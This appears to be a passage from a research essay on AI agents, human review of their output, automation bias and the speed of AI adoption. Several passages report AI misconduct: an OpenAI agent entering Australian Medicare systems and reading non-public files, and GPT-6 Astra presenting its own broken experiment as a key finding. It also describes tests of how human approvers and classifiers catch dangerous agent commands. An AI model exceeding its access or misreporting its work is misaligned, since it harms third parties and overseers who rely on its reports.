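There is the least evidence about who starts the work. The groups of API actions that Anthropic rated most autonomous include regular computer system health checks, meeting reminders, and monitoring an inbox for urgent business messages. A clock or an incoming email probably triggers these actions, but Anthropic doesn't say how common they are.

Quiroz-Gutierrez describes similar agents at Anthropic, where even nontechnical employees have personal agents that monitor their email and calendars, send them to-do lists and brief them before meetings. Somebody set up each agent, so in one sense it is following instructions, much as an alarm clock does. But nobody asks for a particular to-do list, and the agent has to work out what belongs on it. The spreadsheet comparison is weaker here, because a person who didn't ask for an answer may have no rough idea of what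 it should be.

Starting a task is also different from deciding what a company should work on. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced between January and August 2026, although their other work grew greatly.

### Where tool-like use remains

In ordinary chat, AI is still used mostly as a tool. A person types a request, reads the reply and usually types again. The June Economic Index found that explanations, guidance and other conversational replies made up about a third of what Claude produced in chat and Cowork, written documents another third, and code and technical work about a sixth. Because these figures include Cowork, they are an imperfect guide to chat alone. Other companies' chat assistants are probably similar, since a chat window normally does nothing until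 someone writes in it.

The evidence from programming is more mixed. The typical Claude Code turn was short, and most sessions did not run on full automatic approval, so the median user was still giving frequent instructions last winter. But the agent also edits files and runs programs, unlike a system that only returns text. Average use was 20 hours a week in an Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The data on turn length end in mid-February 2026, and if METR's latest doubling time is right, time horizons have doubled nearly three times since then. Users may have become slightly or much more willing to leave the agent alone.

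At the leading AI companies, most of the work AI does no longer fits the description of a tool that waits for instructions. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. At Anthropic, the ratio of agent hours to employee hours reached six to one in August (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). The two companies may count hours differently, so the ratios don't show that Anthropic is twice as far along. People at both companies still start much of this work and interrupt it, but they can't sit in front of every agent while it runs.

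Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. That is possible, but its staff are unusual because they build the product, and one of them told the company's researchers about an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything.

Much less is known about how AI is used outside software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the API tool calls in Anthropic's sample. No other field accounted for more than a few percent. A few percent of a million calls is enough to calculate a statistic, but those calls may come from a handful of enthusiastic firms, so they can't show how a typical hospital or bank uses AI. The logs also exclude firms that run open models on their own machines. The shortage of data on customer service is a particular problem because a member of the public starts each task, and the company responsible for the result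 may have nobody in the conversation.

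## Do people still check what AI produces?

An agent can work alone for hours and still be under human review if someone checks the result before it takes effect. Long unattended runs therefore don't show whether people catch AI's errors, which depends on how thoroughly they check.

To stop an error, a reviewer has to look at the output before the error causes harm. The reviewer also needs the knowledge and time to tell good output from bad, and the power to stop or correct it.

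A company whose AI agent pays its invoices could truthfully say that a human reviews the payments, even if the review doesn't prevent mistakes. The manager may see the payments only after the bank has sent the money, when it is too late to stop a wrong one. The agent may wait for her approval but show her only a supplier's name and a total, so she has nothing to compare the total with. A junior clerk may have the original order but no authority to hold a payment. Or the manager may have everything she needs to catch and stop a wrong payment, but click "approve all" without checking.

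Small weaknesses in review also compound. Suppose a reviewer looks at 90 percent of the output, gets to 90 percent of that in time to act, recognizes 90 percent of the errors she sees in time, and stops 90 percent of those. She stops 0.9⁴ of all errors, or about 66 percent. If any of the four rates is zero, she stops none.

People never caught every error with older tools either. In a 1999 experiment by Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors, students working alone found 63 percent of the mistakes planted in a spreadsheet. So for the comparison with spreadsheets to hold, people need to check AI's work about as well as they checked spreadsheets, though not perfectly.

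### Approving one action at a time

Users' responses to Claude Code's permission requests are some of the best evidence on how people review agents, though Anthropic collected the data and used it to argue for a new default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 percent.

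A high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is reading the requests. If 30 of every 1,000 requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer refuses exactly those 30 and approves 97 percent. A reviewer who refuses 30 at random also approves 97 percent, but on average stops only about one of the bad ones. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were bad.

Anthropic avoided this problem by planting the bad requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but people who click without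 reading also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which could account for some of it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a live database. Working programmers might do much better than 13.6 percent and still do far worse than Panko's students, who knew they were looking for errors.

The experiment also tested the intended replacement for the human, a program that judges each action and blocks risky ones. The program blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Of the 116 it let through, people caught six. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the program's, people would have caught about 16. Keeping the human as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

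On August 14, Anthropic made this program the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Many users had already stopped reviewing individual actions. By June, about half had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

Programmers still do some checking. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Some of them have probably just changed their minds about what they want, but they must have read the plan. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, about 9 percent of the time compared with 5 percent, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's earlier study. People seem to have moved their attention from individual steps to the start of the work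 and to moments when something looks odd. That is a sensible use of limited attention, but approving a good plan won't show them whether the agent later departs from it.

### Reading the finished code

The other traditional checkpoint comes at the end, when a programmer bundles their changes into a "pull request" and a colleague reads it before it joins the main code. Companies that leave agents running overnight often rely on this review, which is under strain. Anthropic says that Claude Code users on company plans who adopted the automatic check submit about 25 percent more pull requests. The share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions.

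In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analyzed data from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, and the average request was 154 percent larger. If both figures describe the same teams, their reviewers faced about five times as much changed code. Reviews took 91 percent longer, and bugs per developer rose by 9 percent. Teams that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, so AI may not have caused all of this. But reviewers probably could not have read that much more code as carefully as before.

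AI-written code may also need more careful review. In December 2025 CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared 470 pull requests from open-source projects. It found about 10.8 problems per pull request written with AI, compared with 6.5 per pull request written by people. CodeRabbit used its own software to count the problems, and it profits when people worry about AI code. Models have also improved a great deal since then. But a lower error rate would help reviewers only if errors fell faster than the amount of code grew.

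### Accepting the machine's answer

People who do look at a machine's answer often accept it too readily. Psychologists described this tendency, called automation bias, long before chat assistants existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students fly a simulated aircraft while watching its gauges. Some had a computer that usually alerted them to problems. When it missed a problem, they responded only 59 percent of the time, while students without the computer responded to the same problems 97 percent of the time. Some students also followed the computer's wrong advice when accurate gauges contradicted it.

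Expertise only partly protects people from accepting an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. All of them examined the scans before rating them and were free to reject the suggestion. Without it, they could presumably have rated many more of the scans with wrong suggestions correctly, so their ability to judge a scan depended partly on the suggestion they had just seen.

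Rare errors are even harder to catch. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that people searching for an object in cluttered images missed it 7 percent of the time when half the images contained one, and 30 percent of the time when only one image in a hundred did. Someone reviewing the work of an AI agent that is nearly always right is in much the same position.

### When the reviewer makes things worse

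A reviewer who overrules the AI improves the result only if she is right often enough. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but it did worse than the better of the two alone by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation.

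The average includes cases where adding a person to the AI improves accuracy and cases where it lowers it. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. People who know the subject better than the AI can tell when to overrule it, but those who know less overrule it when it is right, so letting them do so lowers overall accuracy. The same happens when chess players overrule a modern program.

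The pooled experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and most involved a single judgment about a single case. Later work on language models has found similar results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90 percent. The doctors were using the model for help, though, and nobody had asked them to review its answers.

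For longer and messier work, people still add a lot. The research group Epoch AI regularly gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments, and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so tight that 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, and a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it.

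*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the November round tested newer models, and again none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging about 82 percent. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution about letting a model do the reviewing. Epoch's standard may be strict, since it is one small organization grading possible replacements for its own staff. But Hong and colleagues say Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making, which it dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

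### A longer queue in research

Scientists say they do. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (*AI in Science*, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI. Codreanu told Hall (*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*) that 89 percent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. A quarter of seven hours is an hour and three-quarters. Whether that is enough depends on how much there is to check and on the field. A mathematician can test a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein to learn whether it does what the model predicted.

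About 44 percent of these scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said they had a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses than before. Hall notes that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The backlog is closer to a sign that review is working than that it is failing, because a hypothesis that waits for an experiment hasn't yet misled anyone. It would be more worrying if the backlog disappeared because scientists had started publishing predictions without testing them.

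OpenAI's logs provide a partial check on scientists' self-reports. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. The logs can't show whether someone redid a calculation on paper, and in some follow-ups the scientists only asked for clarification.

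Peer review is under more obvious pressure. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. For the 2027 conference, its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, even after limiting each author to five papers, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions. That is about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members, compared with about eight if the total had stayed at last year's level, and a paper normally needs more than one reader. Submissions were due by November 2, and authors will get decisions on February 1.

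The committee says AI has also made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, so the person who signs a proof may be unable to judge it. STOC's *Call for Papers* therefore requires human authors who take responsibility for the work, and asks for a 20-to-30-minute video in which one of them explains it. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but the *Author Video Instructions* let them reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This saves reviewers time by testing whether the author understands the proof, and it assumes that an author who does has already checked it. A correct proof could be rejected because its author prepared the talk badly.

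Reviewers may use language models too, to support their judgment but not to replace it. Some reviewers will find that rule hard to follow, because there are twice as many papers to read in the same winter period. The conference calls all these rules experiments, so there may be better evidence by next summer.

### Finding out afterwards

Review can also fail by coming too late. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The delay doesn't prove that the cases were discovered late, since a company may take months to investigate something it noticed the same day. But in the best-documented case, the discovery was late too.

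On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into Australian government systems, including a website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, about eight weeks later, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs because of a different incident. It emailed the Australian agency responsible on September 10. Staff there read the message the next day and told the national cyber agency on September 15, 89 days after the breach.

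OpenAI's staff recognized the problem when they saw it and had the power to stop their own agent, but they looked too late. The Australian officials couldn't review anything until the company told them, and OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The agent seems to have been in training or testing at the time, so the case is weaker evidence about offices that use finished products. The 19 cases also don't give a rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many runs its staff have examined, and the count can't include runs that nobody has reviewed.

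### A legal duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people for loans. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

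These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to delay them until December 2, 2027 for systems like the hiring software, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 is therefore not yet evidence that anyone is checking what AI produces.

It might not be good evidence later either. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. They follow bad advice and overrule good advice, as in the experiments on scans and hotel reviews. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because an agency may adopt a faulty system on the grounds that a human will watch it, and may blame that human when it fails. Article 14 goes further than many of the older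 policies by specifying what overseers must be able to do, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch.

Defenders of oversight reply that design and training can improve it, and there is evidence that design can. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for instance by making them decide first. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when the AI just explained its answer. They also liked those interfaces least, so companies that want satisfied customers have a reason to avoid them. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but 3 percent of single actions, which also suggests that what people see, and how often they see it, affects how carefully they check.

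The evidence on training is less encouraging. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to assess its output critically. Those who saw some deliberately wrong advice from a language model scored about 73 percent on diagnosis, while those who saw only correct advice scored about 85 percent. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but bad advice still misled doctors who had been trained.

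Green wants a government agency to show evidence that its staff can oversee an AI system before adopting it. The agency could plant errors among the real cases, as Anthropic did, and count how many its staff stop. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, which also gives the screeners something to find.

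## Do organizations still adopt AI slowly?

Most of the evidence on agents and their reviewers comes from software firms and other early users. People who expect AI to change the rest of the economy slowly enough for workers to adjust often point to factories, which took about forty years to replace steam with electricity. Whether AI is spreading that slowly depends a lot on what counts as adoption.

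### From one steam engine to many motors

The economist Paul David made the factory comparison famous in 1990, when he applied it to computers. According to *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, he wanted to explain why computers had become widespread without a visible effect on productivity figures.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that this arrangement dictated much of the building's design. Machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the steps in production. All the shafts turned from morning to night even if few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

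Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machines in 1883. They usually replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a Connecticut textile mill was turning 1,200 looms this way.

During the 1890s some factories moved to "group drive", which gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a short shaft. A manager could shut down one department while the others kept working. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was at most about 3 percent of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1 percent of those costs.

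The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes where the shafts had been. By 1901 manufacturers were reporting that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Most observers in 1904 expected unit drive to become standard for nearly all large tools, but group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926.

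Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and about 78 percent in 1929. Output per hour of work grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 percent a year afterwards.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay in electrifying factories largely to old plants that still worked and weren't worth replacing. Electricity from utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the 1920s boom. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages had risen 50 to 70 percent faster than prices within a decade, so employers had a new reason to use labor efficiently.

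Some of these causes apply to AI better than others. An office that subscribes to an AI service doesn't have to scrap a building. Its procedures, contracts and trained staff fit the old way of working and may be as hard to replace as a building, but the history of factories isn't enough to show that they are.

### Shorter lags and a dip in the figures

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 47 years after their invention, so electricity was not unusually slow. Newer technologies spread faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) puts the lag at 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000. Part of that drop may be an artefact, since a technology from 2005 hasn't had time to show a 50-year lag. But Comin and Hobijn found the same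 acceleration throughout the previous two centuries.

ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*. Adoption lag measures only how long a technology takes to arrive in a country. On that measure, AI looks thousands of times faster than the telegraph or the car, with a lag of a few days compared with 47 years. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separately estimated how intensively countries used 25 technologies after they arrived. Over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones on arrival times but fell further behind on intensity of use. Early arrival is therefore weak evidence that a technology will soon be heavily used.

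Part of the apparent delay in productivity gains may also be a measurement error. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a firm adopting a major technology also invests in things that national accounts measure badly, such as new procedures and training.

Suppose 100 workers each make one unit a day, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning the work. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent, even though the ten are building something the firm will use for years. Later all 100 go back to ordinary work and make 115 units a day. The accounts record this gain but never recorded the investment that produced it. Measurement therefore understates productivity at first and later overstates its growth, which gives the curve its J shape.

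For computer hardware and software, correcting for this raised the estimated level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent. In the 2018 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues called the equivalent effect for AI "small but growing". The J-curve makes slow adoption harder to identify, because flat productivity could mean firms are reorganizing or that they are hardly using the technology.

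### Four things people call adoption

Measured by how many people use it, AI has been adopted very fast. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that between August 2024 and May 2026, the share of American adults under 65 who used generative AI rose from 45 to 62 percent, and the share of workers who used it for their jobs rose from 33 to 45 percent.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was about 41 percent, according to a calculation from the same survey in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). In the European Union, Eurostat found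 that 20 percent of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier.

Other sources, compared in *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), give much higher adoption rates for firms. Ramp, which handles company payments, found that 55.9 percent of the American businesses in its data paid for AI in September. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization used AI regularly, but over a third of them worked for organizations with revenue above a billion dollars.

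The Census sample is far broader, and most American firms are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that around the turn of the year 18 percent of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Only about one business in ten answered the survey, so its estimates are uncertain too.

Many firms have adopted AI but use it lightly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but on average for only an hour and a half a week. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of the American firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The St. Louis Fed's survey shows similarly light use among workers.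 In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but fewer than 3 percent of job tasks are done with AI by at least half the people who perform them.

The revenue of AI companies might be a better gauge of how intensively customers use AI, since they usually pay more when they use more, but it doesn't show how widely that use has spread. One software firm that runs agents all night may spend more than hundreds of offices that use AI to draft letters.

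Of the firms using AI in Bonney and colleagues' data, two-thirds use it only to help with existing tasks. Among firms that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71 percent had replaced only a few. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 95.7 percent of firms in the same survey saw no effect on their total employment over six months, and the rest split about evenly between gains and losses. However, a firm can thoroughly reorganize its work around AI without changing its headcount, so employment figures alone could miss the change.

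These measures diverge because the steps they count differ so much in effort. A worker can open a chatbot in a minute without anyone's permission, while rebuilding a firm's work around AI takes months and the agreement of many people. In a hypothetical town with 100 firms of ten people each, 600 of the 1,000 workers use a chatbot for an hour of their 40-hour week. Managers at 25 firms say the firm uses AI, and two firms have rebuilt their work around it. Adoption is then 60 percent if measured by workers, 25 percent by firms that report using AI, 1.5 percent by working hours, or 2 percent by firms that have rebuilt their work.

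The same confusion would have arisen in 1895. A survey of firms would have counted the Connecticut mill as electrified, even though nothing on its factory floor had changed except the power source that turned the shaft.

### What happens to pay and jobs

Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) is the most detailed study of what happens after people start using AI. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers, including accountants, journalists and software developers, in 11 occupations that chatbots could easily affect. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours, then compared how users and non-users had fared since chatbots arrived.

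The study found that chatbots had no average effect on earnings or hours up to December 2024, and it ruled out an average effect larger than 2 percent. This held even for people who used chatbots every day and said they saved a lot of time. Among users, 85 percent spent the saved time on other tasks in their job.

Humlum and Vestergaard interpret this as rapid change beneath apparent stability. Where employers actively promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with about 8 percent elsewhere. That is real reorganization, but it looks closer to replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor than to redesigning the factory around electricity, since most of these workers kept their old jobs and added something to them.

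The Danish data also describe chatbots as they were two years ago, before agents could do long tasks alone. And comparing users with non-users would miss an effect that affected everyone in an occupation, for instance if customers stopped paying for translations.

More recent American data show a possible effect on young workers. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but the firms that had adopted chatbots were not driving it, so it may have had another cause, at least up to 2024. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reviews the evidence and calls it inconclusive.

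Executives expect AI to have larger effects soon. Nine in ten of those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on jobs or productivity over the past three years. The average prediction for the next three years was 1.4 percent higher productivity and 0.7 percent fewer jobs. Even if that prediction is right, the change would be modest by the standard of the 1920s.

### Companies that make the technology

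At Anthropic and OpenAI, agents now log several hours for every hour an employee works, but these companies are unlike other organizations. Their staff work mostly on computers, and software can check much of that work automatically. They also don't need a contract with a supplier, and they can change the product when it doesn't fit the work.

The first large factory to use group drive, in which each electric motor powers a group of machines, was probably General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York. By early 1892 it had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. General Electric made electric motors, and its salesmen used the plant as an example. Group drive did catch on, so anyone who treated the plant as a preview of other factories would have been right about the direction. But electric motors didn't supply half of the power for American factory machinery until about 1919, 27 years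 later.

Anthropic may turn out to be a leading indicator for the wider economy, but its own use of AI provides little evidence about whether other firms are two or twenty years behind.

### Can an agent shorten the wait?

The best argument that companies will adopt AI faster than they adopted the electric motor is that AI agents could join a company much as new employees do. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted such "drop-in remote workers". A company doesn't rebuild its offices when it hires someone. The new employee gradually learns how the place works by reading the files, asking colleagues and making mistakes. If an agent could do the same through the company's existing email and software, the company could adopt AI about as quickly as it can hire.

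This argument has some merit. According to WIPO's report, technologies spread quickly when they can use existing infrastructure, and agents can use the software that offices already have. Some of the current delay also comes from people learning to use AI. The St. Louis Fed found that workers who had used it for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. An agent that learned the job itself would spare its colleagues part of that effort.

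But factories could also adopt electricity without reorganizing, by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. This was easy but changed little, because most of the benefit came from rearranging the factory. If AI follows the same pattern, firms might adopt AI agents quickly and still wait years for large gains.

But agents could save an office a much larger share of its costs than the first motors saved a factory. Coal was at most about 3 percent of a factory's costs, while wages are often more than half of an office's. Suppose wages are 60 percent of costs and agents take over a quarter of the work at a tenth of the price. If the firm then cuts its wage bill to match, it saves 13.5 percent of its total costs without redesigning anything. Slow gains from the first motors are therefore a poor reason to expect slow gains from agents that can replace an employee's work. Anyone who expects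 a delay has to show that agents can't do this yet, or that something other than cost holds firms back.

Liability may be one reason organizations adopt AI slowly. An employer is responsible for an AI agent's mistakes much as it is for an employee's. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a fare. The St. Louis Fed's data suggest that such risks, along with privacy rules, reduce AI use. The share of medical secretaries predicted to use AI, given their tasks, is 61 percent, but only 16.8 percent do. Use is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatment and checking that documents comply with the rules.

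Health care businesses have adopted AI despite the rules they face. In the Census survey, 27.6 percent of health and social care businesses used it in early October, slightly more than businesses in general. Caution seems to affect which tasks businesses give AI more than whether they use it.

When rules delay adoption, governments can also speed it up by changing them. Genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to approval. American farmers took about ten years to plant genetically modified cotton on 80 percent of their cotton land, while South African farmers took five, partly because their government had simplified approvals.

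Tacit knowledge, the part of a job that nobody has written down, also slows adoption. For example, a new bookkeeper learns from experience that one supplier always sends its invoices twice. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, they were weak at picking out which findings mattered, which is roughly the judgment people acquire on the job.

Not all such knowledge stays hidden, however. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant trained on past customer-support conversations helped the least experienced staff most. They took this as a sign that it was passing on the habits of the best workers. An agent may learn quickly where work leaves a written record, as support chats do, but it will have a harder time learning what people only say in person.

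The remaining reply is that firms must redesign their work whatever the agent can do, because someone has to decide what it may access or change and who checks it. In Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained staff, 28 percent of workers used them daily, compared with about 7 percent where the employer did nothing, though employers that are keen on AI may also attract workers who are. In the Census data, firms that had built AI into more of their functions, or had invested more in operating it, were more likely to report job losses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds no significant link between individual workers' use of AI for their tasks and job losses once it accounts for those differences between firms. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if large effects required decisions by the firm.

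If agents were already removing the delay, firms should be adopting AI faster than they planned. In early 2025, about 9 percent of American firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use by the end of June matched that expectation. In April 2026, about 18 percent used AI and about 22 percent expected to by the fall. By early October, 24.6 percent were using it, so firms have recently adopted AI slightly faster than they planned.

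That is the first hint of an acceleration, and it is small. Growth looks fairly ordinary. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that firms' use rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. Under a broader survey question, use rose by about 42 percent in the eleven months to October 2026. The second rise was smaller in percentage terms but larger in percentage points, which is usual for a technology in the early middle of a normal spread. The survey also doesn't distinguish firms that use AI agents from firms where someone asked a chatbot to edit an email.

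Agents could spread through new companies even if established organizations remain slow to adopt them. Electric motors brought the largest gains in new factories, whose owners had no shafts to tear out, and a company that starts today can likewise plan its work around agents from the first day. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more. Such firms would still have to win customers from established ones. That could happen quickly in software but would take much longer for hospitals, where a newcomer needs licences, buildings and patients' trust.

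## If a background fact lapses, which conclusions fall with it?

Tool-like use, human review and slow adoption are not lapsing at the same pace. Few analogies depend on all three, so when one lapses, some arguments about AI are not weakened.

An argument by analogy depends on a fact about the past case if that case would have turned out differently without it. The spreadsheet argument depends on human review, because users wouldn't have caught the errors if nobody had looked at the figures. It doesn't depend on slow adoption, because users would probably have caught about as many errors if every firm had bought spreadsheets in the same year. Such judgments are often guesses, since they concern histories that never happened. Sometimes a comparison helps. New factories, for example, had no shafts to tear out, so they give some idea of what electricity could do without that obstacle.

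### Losing a reason to believe something

The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, distinguishes two ways in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Suppose someone has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that some are not. This gives her a reason to think her conclusion is false, which Pollock calls a rebutting defeater. Now Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater because it removes her reason to believe Herbert but tells her nothing about swans, so Herbert could still be right by accident.

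The lapse of a background fact normally undercuts, which is why an expired analogy can still have a true conclusion.

When a background fact lapses, a conclusion that rested on it usually loses support but may still be true. The exception is a conclusion that can't be true without that fact. For example, if nobody reads an AI agent's output, the claim that users catch its errors is false. The broader claim that the errors get caught loses support, but it may still be true because checking software might catch them.

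Pollock also holds that a conclusion stands as long as at least one argument for it survives. Someone who finds that an analogy has expired should therefore look for other arguments for its conclusion before giving it up.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

People who expect AI to complement workers often cite the cash machine, as Schickling (2026), chief economist of the investment firm Vanguard, did in August. Cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, yet banks kept employing tellers.

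The best-known figures come from *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015), which reports that a typical urban bank branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks competed for customers by opening more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time selling financial products to customers they knew. Taken alone, these figures imply that urban branches lost about 7 percent of their tellers overall, since 13 × 1.43 is 18.6, down from 20. But *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2015) finds that full-time-equivalent teller jobs nationwide grew by 2 percent a year from 2000.

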